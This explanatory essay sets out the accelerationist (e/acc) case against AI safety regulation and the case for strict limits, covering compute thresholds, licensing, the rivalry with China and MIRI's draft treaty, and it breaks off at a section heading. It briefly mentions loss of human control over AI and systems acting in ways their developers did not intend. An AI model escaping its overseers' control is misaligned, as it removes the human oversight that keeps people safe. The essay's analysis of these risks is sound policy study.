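# The accelerationist charge that AI safety proposals are unreasonable

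## Who the accelerationists are and whom they call doomers

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a movement that began online in 2022. Its adherents want companies to develop artificial intelligence as fast as they can, and they oppose regulating it. Many people who have never used the label agree with them, including venture capitalists, software developers and advisers to President Trump. The term "accelerationists" covers both groups. Accelerationists call their opponents, AI safety advocates, "doomers". These advocates want rules meant to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over AI.

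Accelerationists often complain that safety advocates ask for extreme measures. The standard example is a limit so low that it would have covered AI models already in public use. A second complaint, also made by some people who share the fear of catastrophe, is that such demands are bad tactics, because lawmakers who hear an unreasonable request from safety advocates will discount the reasonable ones. Either complaint could be right while the other is wrong. An extreme proposal might still move the debate in its supporters' direction, and a modest one might fail because its opponents made it look extreme.

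### From a newsletter to a political faction

The earliest known trace of e/acc is a May 2022 newsletter by four people writing under their Twitter names, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle. "Beff Jezos" announced the movement in a tweet the same month and later admitted, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, that the announcement was partly a joke. The name, short for "effective accelerationism", is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has come to worry a great deal about AI. In a Twitter audio discussion in March 2023, "Beff" recalled that the founders met in such discussions and bonded over "ripping on EAs and AI safety" (transcript on diyhpl.us, 2023).

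The doctrine borrowed its vocabulary from physics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022), beff started from a theory about the origin of life and concluded that the universe favours whatever captures and uses more energy. He argued that intelligence and capitalism both do this, and that people should speed the process up. He professed no particular loyalty to biological life as the carrier of intelligence, but it seems unlikely that everyone who later put "e/acc" in a profile meant to endorse that view. The founders could be milder about safety work than their slogans. The New Atlantis quotes Bayeslord calling reliability engineering valuable, though he added that he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

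The alarm that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave e/acc an audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop developing anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. In May leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement about the "risk of extinction from AI", published by the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. By September The Irish Times (2023) had reported that two of Silicon Valley's best-known investors, Marc Andreessen (co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz) and Garry Tan (head of the startup incubator Y Combinator), had the "e/acc" tag in their profiles. In October Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist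 Manifesto", which listed "existential risk" among the enemies of progress. When OpenAI's board briefly dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, that November, Lichtenberg (2023) wrote that Andreessen's posts amounted to an "I told you so".

The New Atlantis reports that the musician Grimes, who moved in these circles, warned the founders of e/acc in March 2023 that they were frightening people into pushing for government regulation. Accelerationists now make much the same tactical complaint about safety advocates.

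On 1 December 2023 Forbes identified "Beff Jezos" as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Forensic analysts at the University of Colorado Denver found that Verdon's voice matched Jezos's. *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023) quoted Andreessen calling him a "patron saint of techno-optimism". Verdon had by then founded Extropic, which Fortune (2023) describes as an AI hardware startup, so he had a financial interest in the growth of AI. That does not make his arguments wrong, but it is relevant when accelerationists attribute safety advocates' views to commercial interests.

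After the 2024 presidential election, the centre of accelerationism moved to Washington. David Sacks, a venture investor, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and he has remained influential since leaving the post. Meanwhile, people began to use the e/acc label more loosely. *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a September 2026 guide from Texas Public Radio, applies it to more or less anyone with an aggressively optimistic view of AI. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a field guide from the advocacy group Higher Ground Institute, does not use the label for any of its six factions: Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists.

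According to Gage's guide, Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that may spend without limit on campaigns), and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. But Gage also reports that by 6 November the Tech Right's committees had spent $27.9 million on the November 2026 congressional elections, while those of the AI Safety and AI Populist factions had spent $44.4 million.

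### Four grounds for the same charge

People call safety proposals extreme for different reasons, so an answer that satisfies some of them will not persuade others.

Adherents of e/acc proper object to any limit on AI, so raising a threshold tenfold would not answer their objection. beff holds that nobody can steer a system as complicated as a civilisation from the top, and that the attempt suppresses the variety it needs to adapt.

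The technology right around the White House makes one argument about national rivalry and another about business. Texas Public Radio distinguishes it from e/acc by the first argument: the technology right wants the United States to dominate and fears that regulation would let China overtake it. The business argument concerns regulatory capture, in which large firms shape the rules to shut out small ones. Sacks and Andreessen belong to this camp, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia argues on the same side. Politics and investment overlap here; *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that the directors of one political group, Innovation Council Action, include executives of Sacks's venture firm. The camp does not always deny the danger. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), from Freedom Bunker, a partisan site that admires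 Sacks, quotes him as calling loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about" in May 2025. He objected that the AI company Anthropic, whose warnings he was discussing, had hyped these concerns far beyond the evidence.

Open-source developers have a more practical objection. They publish their work for anyone to copy and change, so they may have no way to obey a rule that holds them responsible for what strangers do with a copy. Open-source programmers were already refusing to accept liability for their users' decisions in the late 1990s, according to The New Atlantis. Some open-source developers would accept rules for more dangerous future systems and object only to rules for present ones. Large companies make a version of the case too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta regards the concentration of AI in a few firms as the real danger and broad access as the safeguard, according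 to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. But he has also signalled that Meta may keep its most powerful future models closed.

Another group is libertarian policy analysts at think tanks such as the Cato Institute and the R Street Institute. They start from the presumption that people may build new things without asking permission, and that the law should deal with harms when they occur. They applied the same presumption to the internet and drones long before AI was a political subject. A requirement to get a licence first directly contradicts it, whatever the technology.

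These groups overlap, of course. Andreessen wore the e/acc tag in 2023 and was funding the technology right's campaigns three years later.

### What the people called doomers ask for

"Doomer" and "decel", short for decelerationist, are terms used by opponents of the people they describe. Sacks speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". "Doomer" is now also used by people who don't mean it as an insult. A September 2026 Africanews item uses "The doomers" as a plain heading and lists under it Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. Amodei's company builds frontier models, the most capable of their time. Calling both him and Yudkowsky doomers identifies a worry they share,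 but not what either wants governments to do.

The most demanding safety advocates want a halt. Signatories of the March 2023 letter asked for a short pause. Senator Bernie Sanders went further in September 2026, calling for a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in every domain), a treaty with China, and an immediate pause until scientists have established safety rules.

Others would let development continue but require a company to get a government licence before it trains or releases a powerful model. Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023. People often disagree about whether a given plan amounts to licensing. In August 2026 Sacks attacked a plan, which he attributed to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, for a body modelled on FINRA, the American stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation. As quoted by Freedom Bunker, he dismissed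 the "self-regulating" part as cover for government approval of each release, and called the result a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for their licences.

Disclosure rules require much less. A company may build and release what it likes if it publishes its safety plans, follows them and reports serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, works roughly this way. The phrase "strict limits" applies to halts, caps and licensing but not to disclosure, and much of the argument over who is being unreasonable comes from treating all these proposals as one programme.

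Press accounts do little to show who counts as an accelerationist or a doomer. In September 2026, The New York Times sorted politicians under "Regulate" and "Don't Regulate". It listed Sanders, who has proposed a pause and a permanent ban, under "Regulate" with Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, whose joint bill would let people sue when an AI system harms them. Individuals also change their positions. According to the same newspaper, Altman favoured regulation in 2023, had softened his support by mid-2025, and said in September 2026 that it might be time to slow down.

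Not everyone who wants AI regulated is a safety advocate in this sense, either. Researchers such as Timnit Gebru, who study the harm that AI does now through bias or surveillance, often regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Populists on the left and right care more about jobs, children and the power of AI companies.

### The terms in which the proposals are written

Many of the disputed proposals use numbers to define which models they cover, so the charge that they go too far can be checked partly by calculation.

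A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers step by step until the model gets good at predicting text. The developer may then keep the model closed, holding the weights on its own machines and letting customers send in questions, or it may publish the weights. Anyone can download, run and alter a model with published weights, which is called an open-weight model. People usually alter it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller collection of examples. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training and can make a model better at medicine or law, but it can also remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The developer cannot recall published copies, so a law requiring it to be able to shut a model down suits closed models much better than open ones.

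Some proposals use a test score, usually on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), to decide which models are powerful enough to regulate. Dan Hendrycks, who later became director of the Center for AI Safety, published the test with colleagues in 2020. It has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random gets about 25 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-3 got about 44 per cent in 2020, and GPT-4 got 86 per cent in 2023. Because MMLU measures general knowledge, a high score is evidence that a model is capable, but only indirect evidence that it could do harm.

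The more common yardstick is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication (or similar step) on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare it to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. A rule of thumb gives the approximate amount:

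training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model processes a token, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so the sum is

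6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations every second would need about ten years to do that much. (For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only the active ones count.)

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI introduced the first one, which required reporting for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used the same number. This threshold is a little over 300 times the compute used to train GPT-3. A model with 500 billion parameters would reach it after training on about 33 trillion tokens.

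Regulators like such thresholds because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and because large amounts of compute cost so much that the rule doesn't affect universities and small firms. Pistillo and colleagues favour them only as a filter that triggers a closer look. They also want a way to update the number, because better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given level of ability, so a model below the line may in time match an older one above it. Cheaper chips cause the opposite problem, since more developers can afford to cross the line if it stays fixed.

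## The accelerationist case against restricting AI

Accelerationists had published nearly all the arguments they use today by the end of 2023. beff's *Notes* came first, in July 2022. Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) then made the case for a general audience. According to Shin's *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (2023), he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. Andreessen's manifesto followed in October.

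Jeremy Howard, the most careful of these writers, does not belong to the movement. He teaches machine learning, co-founded the research group fast.ai, and thinks AI may well become the most powerful technology in history. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that strict limits would make that prospect worse. He was criticising "Frontier AI Regulation", a white paper published the same month by a group that included many people with ties to OpenAI and Google. The white paper proposed safety standards for frontier models and a supervisory authority to enforce them, possibly through licences.

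### The will of the universe

beff turns his theory about energy into a duty to follow "the will of the universe". A reader replied under the post with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return useful nitrogen to the soil. Nature's tendencies don't tell anyone what to do. A contributor to the forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc* reports that adherents who hear this objection switch to another claim, that nobody can win a fight against the universe. But if regulators cannot affect the outcome, there is no reason to oppose them.

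In interviews, Verdon seems more worried about culture than about thermodynamics. The investor Joe Lonsdale, introducing a conversation with him, presents e/acc as opposing movements that spread distrust of technology, and partly blames dystopian science fiction for the public's pessimism. In the March 2023 audio discussion on diyhpl.us, "Beff" complained of a "hallmonitor complex" of people who want to control everyone else's lives. These cultural complaints explain the movement's tone, but they don't show that any particular rule is bad. Six more ordinary arguments might persuade an outsider.

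### Delay costs lives and wealth

Accelerationists argue that AI will find cures and prevent accidents, so slowing it down means some people will die who could have lived. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, calls such deaths "a form of murder". Citing the economist William Nordhaus, he also says that the creators of a technology keep about 2 per cent of its economic value and society gets the other 98. If that holds for AI, the public would lose the most from a delay. From this point of view, safety advocates are unreasonable because they would accept a large and certain loss to avoid a speculative one.

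Andreessen's best precedent is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and the country never built them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that a new technology must wait until someone has shown it to be safe. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), who have no stake in the dispute, take a similar view in *Why They Disagree*. They describe underinvestment in nuclear power as arguably the result of a badly conducted public debate about risk, and say it made global warming worse.

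Whether delay is worth it depends on a comparison that Andreessen does not make. Let *L* be the number of lives that AI would save each year, *T* the length of the delay in years, and *N* the number of people alive. Let *r* be the amount by which the delay lowers the probability that AI kills everyone. The delay costs *T* × *L* lives and saves, on average, *r* × *N*. It breaks even when

*r* = *T* × *L* / *N*.

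About 60 million people die each year, out of a population of about 8 billion. Suppose AI would prevent one death in ten, or 6 million a year. A six-month pause would then mean 3 million more deaths, and it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.04 percentage points. Even if AI would prevent every death, that threshold would be only about 0.4 points.

So the argument is weak against a short pause, unless the pause would do nothing for safety, but it gets stronger as the delay gets longer. Under the same assumptions, a twenty-year halt has to lower the risk by 1.5 points, and the loss of life from a permanent ban has no upper limit. The calculation also assumes that saving those lives depends on the kind of AI that the rule restricts. That is doubtful for medicine, where narrower systems may provide much of the benefit, and the white paper that Howard attacks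 excluded narrow models from its definition of frontier AI.

### Many competing AIs or a few controlled ones

People who fear AI often want fewer developers under closer supervision. Accelerationists think this is backwards. beff borrows a result from population genetics, Fisher's fundamental theorem, according to which a population's average fitness improves in proportion to how much its members vary. In the simplest case, where organisms just copy themselves, the rule is

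change in average fitness = variance in fitness / average fitness.

If half the population leaves one copy each and half leaves three, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next generation's average is 2.5. If every member is identical, the variance is zero and the average stays the same. beff relies on this theorem when he complains that control from the top suppresses variety. He adds that the people in charge use models far too simple for what they are trying to control, that information degrades on its way up to them, and that corruption at the top spoils the whole system.

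In the theorem, "fitness" means the number of copies left behind, so a scam that spreads quickly is very fit. Verdon needs the further premise that competition selects for what is good for people. A commenter under *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a forum post about Verdon, says the sides differ mainly on this point, whether markets have an "inherently aligning" effect on AI. The commenter also objects to the claim that Verdon would welcome a murderous AI, since Verdon does not expect one. His reason is that conscious intelligences would outcompete unconscious ones in evolution, but he offers no evidence for this. And since he doesn't mind whether the winners are biological, his confidence in them gives humans little reassurance.

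Howard reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that most people mean no harm, so defenders would vastly outnumber attackers if everyone had the best AI. He points to computer security, where secrecy has a poor record and outsiders find many of the flaws. He also cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who warn that licensing would leave a handful of companies supplying everyone, and that this monoculture might worsen security risks. If Howard is right, asking for strict limits in the name of safety is a mistake, because the limits defeat that purpose.

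But outnumbering attackers helps defenders only if defending is not much harder than attacking. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who expects advanced AI to be uncontrollable, argues that an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while defenders must guard against every possible one. In software, defenders can at least send a repair to millions of machines overnight, but nobody can distribute a vaccine that fast.

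Howard's answer is to guard the dangerous equipment and leave the AI alone. If criminals could use a benchtop DNA printer to make a pathogen, he would secure the printers. He admits that this would be a big job, but thinks it would be smaller and less intrusive than restricting the world's computers. He also expects AI to help find the equipment that needs protecting. The programme is sensible and would be worth carrying out under any policy on AI, but it depends on defenders finding each danger before an attacker does.

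### A claim that nobody can test

Andreessen has two objections to the idea that AI might kill everyone. He calls it a "category error", because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and it can't want to kill anyone any more than a toaster can. He also calls it unscientific, asking what the testable hypothesis is and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. If there is no answer, then safety advocates are demanding sacrifices based on something like a religious belief, and he compares them to a cult.

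The toaster comparison proves little, because a chess program has no desires either, yet it reliably beats people who want to win. The risk depends on whether a system pursues some result effectively and whether its designers control which result it pursues. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the essay, noticed that Andreessen is also inconsistent about this. Early on, Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor with infinite compassion, but when he discusses danger, he describes AI as mere code.

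Andreessen's demand for a test is fairer. Nobody can directly test the prediction that AI will end the world, but people can check many of the claims behind it. Yampolskiy, for example, says that current systems already behave in ways nobody intended, and that developers discover some of their abilities only after release. If each new generation of models surprised its developers less than the last, that would weaken his argument. Andreessen is entitled to ask safety advocates which results would change their minds. They can ask him the same question, since the claim that AI will stay under control is also a forecast.

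Truong and colleagues tried to find exactly where the two sides' arguments diverge. They collected transcripts of 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests have included Andreessen, Verdon and Yudkowsky. A group of language models then broke each argument about AI into five kinds of premises: facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. The models also added premises that an argument needed but the speaker had left unstated. The 26 optimistic and 43 pessimistic conclusions about extinction made 1,118 possible pairs, of which 1,072 contained a real disagreement. For each of these, the models looked for the root, the earliest premise on which the two speakers conflict.

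In the September 2026 revision of the paper, the root of the disagreement was a causal claim in about 40 per cent of cases, a forecast in 26 per cent, a fact in 19 per cent and a value judgement in only 11 per cent. The central causal question is whether a complex system's designers determine how it behaves or it develops behaviour they could not anticipate. In a pair that the paper works through in full, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, holds that engineers can control AI through its design, and Yampolskiy holds that nobody can control a superintelligence. When Andreessen writes that AI is "built by people" and "controlled by people", he relies on much the same premise as LeCun.

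These percentages are less reliable than they look. The 1,072 disagreements reuse the same 69 conclusions, so one unusual guest can affect dozens of pairs. The paper cites earlier work in which language models tended to attribute too many disagreements to causal beliefs, the largest category here. The categories are also hard to separate. The paper classes LeCun and Yampolskiy's dispute as factual, but it could easily be classed as causal.

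Still, it is believable that only a small share of the disagreements are about values. Andreessen and Yampolskiy both say they want to save lives. If Andreessen came to think designers do not control what they build, his concern for lives would give him a reason to slow down. The same may not be true of beff, whose indifference to biological life is a difference in values.

### Baptists and bootleggers

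The argument from regulatory capture borrows its terms from Prohibition. Devout Baptists campaigned for a ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was destroying society, and bootleggers got rich once the ban passed. Andreessen sees the same two groups in AI. The Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a few approved companies from start-ups and open-source developers. He thinks the bootleggers get what they want even when the Baptists are right, because the Baptists are naive and the bootleggers are cynical.

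His example is banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail". Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, and the same banks are now much larger. He thinks the banks captured the reform. Fixed costs are one way this can happen. If complying with a rule costs $2 million, a start-up with a $10 million budget must spend a fifth of it on compliance, while a company that spends $100 billion must spend only 0.002%.

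Members of the technology right have increasingly relied on this argument, usually casting Anthropic as the bootlegger. In an October 2025 post on X, Sacks accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear and blamed it for a rush of state legislation. Huang said on the podcast No Priors in January 2026 that companies which ask governments for more regulation have an obvious conflict of interest. On this theory, even a safety proposal that looks moderate is unreasonable, because its real purpose is to hurt competitors.

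A selfish motive doesn't make a proposal wrong, however, and Andreessen acknowledges this but still questions his opponents' motives. He also stretches "bootlegger" to include anyone paid to work on AI risk. Jacobs followed one of the links cited for that claim and found a Stanford project that had reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns.

Opponents of regulation also have money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that would bear the costs of regulation, and Nvidia sells chips that would go unsold under a cap on training. The size of the banks is poor evidence about what the Act did, because several of the biggest mergers took place during the crisis, before Congress passed it.

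The argument is strongest against licensing. Howard points out that a newcomer would need permission to build anything as good as what the leading companies already have. Those companies would know the licensing board well and would have a strong incentive to influence it. He thinks such a board might become the most powerful group in the world. A safety advocate who takes this seriously can try to write rules that apply only to the largest developers, which is one reason to favor a high compute threshold.

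### Policing every computer

Howard's main argument, which concerns enforcement, is that nobody can guarantee that a powerful general-purpose model will never do harm in anyone's hands, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A law requiring such a guarantee would therefore force developers to keep the model closed. The few people with full access would then have a great advantage over everyone else, including the governments that regulate them.

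Others will want the same advantage. Some will steal the weights, which are easy to copy. Some will train their own model, at a cost Howard estimated in 2023 at about $100 million, which most governments and large corporations could easily afford. Others may pool ordinary gaming hardware over the internet to train one. To stop all of them, the authorities would have to watch every computer in the world. Howard quotes Yo Shavit, a researcher who has designed ways to monitor AI chips, as saying that surveillance of personal computers on that scale would be ethically unacceptable. Yudkowsky has already proposed airstrikes on unauthorised data centres. Howard concludes that anyone who wants the guarantee has to accept measures like these, and that a society that accepted them would give up the openness it has had since the Enlightenment.

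Howard is right that gamers own enough hardware for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order. A good gaming card performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 32,000 cards could finish the run in about a year if every card ran at full speed and never had to wait for the others. Gamers own far more cards than that. But the cards would have to exchange results constantly, and home internet connections are extremely slow compared with the links inside a data centre. Recruiting tens of thousands of strangers in secret would also be difficult. Shavit raised the problem of personal computers as a reason to monitor only the specialised chips in large data centres.

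A more basic problem is that Howard expects perfection from the white paper. Tax laws are useful even though some people evade them and countries don't use military force against tax havens. A rule that caught nearly all the largest training runs could still provide more time, even if it missed a few. Howard would presumably reply that the few it missed would belong to the worst people. That is a serious point if one dangerous model is enough to cause a catastrophe, but in that case his own proposal to give everyone such models looks very risky.

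Howard would prefer to regulate the use of AI and not its development. He argues that building a model cannot be harmful, because a model that nobody uses cannot hurt anyone. The premise is true, but developers constantly use their models while building them. If they connect an unfinished model to the internet or let it run programs, it can do damage before anyone has decided whether to release it. Howard also assumes that there is plenty of time, citing two forecasters who put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at below 1 per cent. Someone who expects it within a few years has much less reason to wait.

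### A rival state would take the lead

In *Why AI will save the world*, Andreessen writes that the "single greatest risk of AI" is that China will achieve global dominance in the technology and the West will not. He expects the Chinese Communist Party to spread its own AI wherever it builds telephone networks, lends money or supplies popular apps. His remedy, as summarised in The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, is for American companies large and small to build as aggressively as they can, and for open-source AI to spread without barriers. On this view, safety advocates are unreasonable because they are in effect asking for unilateral disarmament.

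Horowitz still makes the argument, with more stress on open source. In a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), he blames the Biden administration for favouring closed models while Chinese developers published theirs. He says that American companies and universities now run the Chinese models, and that whoever trains a model decides what it tells people about Tiananmen Square.

Huang has argued that the United States should keep selling chips abroad, including to China, so that the world's developers keep relying on American technology, a conclusion that suits Nvidia. In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race and complained about American regulation. Nvidia then issued a milder statement in which he said that China was only just behind the United States.

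Accelerationists disagree about whether restricting open-weight models would help or hurt the United States in a race with China. Publishing the weights of the best American models seems to work against staying ahead, because Chinese companies can download them too. Horowitz argues that Chinese spies or employees would get hold of the secrets anyway, so closing the models only slows down Americans. Others in the same camp would prefer to keep the technology at home.

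The argument from China works against a limit only if the limit would slow American companies by enough to matter, China would carry on regardless, and a Chinese lead would be worse than whatever the limit was meant to prevent. Safety advocates reject the last premise, because if nobody can control a superintelligence, it makes no difference who built it. Andreessen can leave this possibility out because he has already decided that AI will do what its owners want. So the argument works best on people who agree with him about extinction, and it won't convince anybody else without his other arguments.

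The argument about the race with China is stronger against a unilateral halt than against one that China joins. Many safety advocates accept this, which is why they talk about treaties. The argument can also conflict with other accelerationist arguments. A government that takes the race seriously enough may want to supervise its leading laboratories closely and guard their secrets, which would produce the concentrated power that Howard fears.

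### What remains against a mild rule

A law modeled on California's SB 53 would require only disclosure, and only from the largest developers. Complying would delay a release by no more than a few days, so the delay would cause hardly any deaths. The law would not limit the number of competing AIs. It would not require surveillance of home computers, because the companies it covers are few and well known. It would slow American companies so little that China would gain almost nothing. By making companies report accidents, it would also provide some of the evidence of danger that accelerationists say is missing.

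Howard supports rules of this kind. He would require companies to disclose how they built a model, as food makers do with nutrition labels, and to reveal when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He also favours advance safety checks for certain connections and regulation of high-risk uses such as medicine. His essay therefore doesn't support the claim that every safety proposal is extreme.

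Regulatory capture is harder to rule out. Even a short form takes some work to complete, and a fixed threshold would eventually cover small companies. But these are objections to the rule's details, and lawmakers can answer them by exempting small developers or raising the threshold. Only e/acc proper has a reason to reject the rule whatever its details, and even beff writes of "over-regulating", which suggests that some regulation might be acceptable.

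Andreessen's essay obscures how much the proposals differ. He says the Baptists want "bizarre and extreme restrictions" ranging from a ban on AI development to airstrikes and nuclear war, a range that doesn't include disclosure rules. Jacobs objected that Andreessen treats Yudkowsky's views as the position of the whole group, even though Yudkowsky is about as unusual as critics of AI get.

Accelerationists also resist mild rules because such rules may grow. A government office set up to read safety plans may later start to approve them. Sacks's gibe about a "DMV for AI" plays on this fear. Howard shares it, and warns that society may be unable to undo a bad regulation once somebody profits from it. As an example, he quotes three policy experts on leaded petrol, which stayed on sale for decades after people knew that lead was poisonous. The example is strange because leaded petrol was a commercial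 product and, according to the passage he quotes, companies developed safer alternatives only when legislators stepped in.

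## The case for strict limits and halts

Accelerationists fear that mild rules will grow into strict ones, and one group of safety advocates has published a plan for this. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, released a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, concede that governments will not sign it soon. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to a halt, which might last for decades.

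Supporters of a halt think the danger from AI is so large that stopping is the cautious choice, not an extreme one. They think anyone who accepted their estimate of the danger would agree.

### "Shut it all down"

For a long time Yudkowsky had little hope that anyone would stop. On 1 April 2022 he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky thought it obvious that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers intend.

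A year later, Yudkowsky was slightly more hopeful because friends had told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing of the risk, tended to say that maybe nobody should build superhuman AI. An open letter had also just called for a six-month pause. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for Time magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) called the pause better than nothing but said he had not signed the letter because it asked for too little. AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its present abilities, and he guessed that making a superhuman system safe could take at least half as long. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but he expected a failure with superhuman AI to kill everyone.

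So he asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down every large cluster of GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap training compute, at a level he did not specify, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. He said he might exempt systems trained only on biology, but would drop that exemption if it complicated matters at all. He made no separate provision for existing models, although closing every large cluster would presumably take the biggest services offline.

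Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argued the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They would make it illegal to keep more than a few advanced chips without international supervision, and suggest a limit of eight of the best chips of 2024. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's companion site, would commit member states to preventing superintelligence while preserving access to AI that stays well clear of it. *Article III* would create an International Superintelligence Agency, with a conference of all the members and a smaller executive council. Under *Article IV*, anyone could train a model using less than 10²² FLOP without oversight, and two-thirds of the council could grant exemptions from the limits on larger runs.

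### A treaty between the United States and China

Scher and colleagues would give most of the power to the United States and China, which would form the first executive council and could each veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without any means of stopping others might last a couple of years. They therefore accept much of the accelerationist argument about China, and list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

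The treaty would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty would not restrict runs below 10²² FLOP. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

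A limit on hardware supports the limits on training. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any hobbyists. Under realistic but optimistic assumptions, an unsupervised developer with sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower training threshold of 10²² operations and two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴.

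Models trained before the treaty could stay in use. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and they see no way to recall those with published weights. Instead, they would forbid anyone to train an existing model further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Users of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, could keep it, but nobody could train another like it from scratch. Scher and colleagues compare setting limits below the level of existing models to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great powers scrapped dozens of existing warships. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, also proposed thresholds below that level.

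This arrangement is safe only if existing models are too weak to help much in building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues thought so in August 2025, though not with much confidence. If a model can already cause a catastrophe or automate AI research, governments have to control how people use it, which is harder and more intrusive than controlling training. By this reasoning, the exemption for old models becomes riskier with every capable model that companies release before the treaty takes effect.

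In the most intrusive part of their plan, Scher and colleagues would restrict research on more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI and on better AI chips. If the technical body prohibited a line of research outright, nobody could fund, publish or teach it. Governments would interview researchers and track where they worked. This might be possible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and they would not restrict research on specific applications such as drug discovery.

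### PauseAI's shifting line

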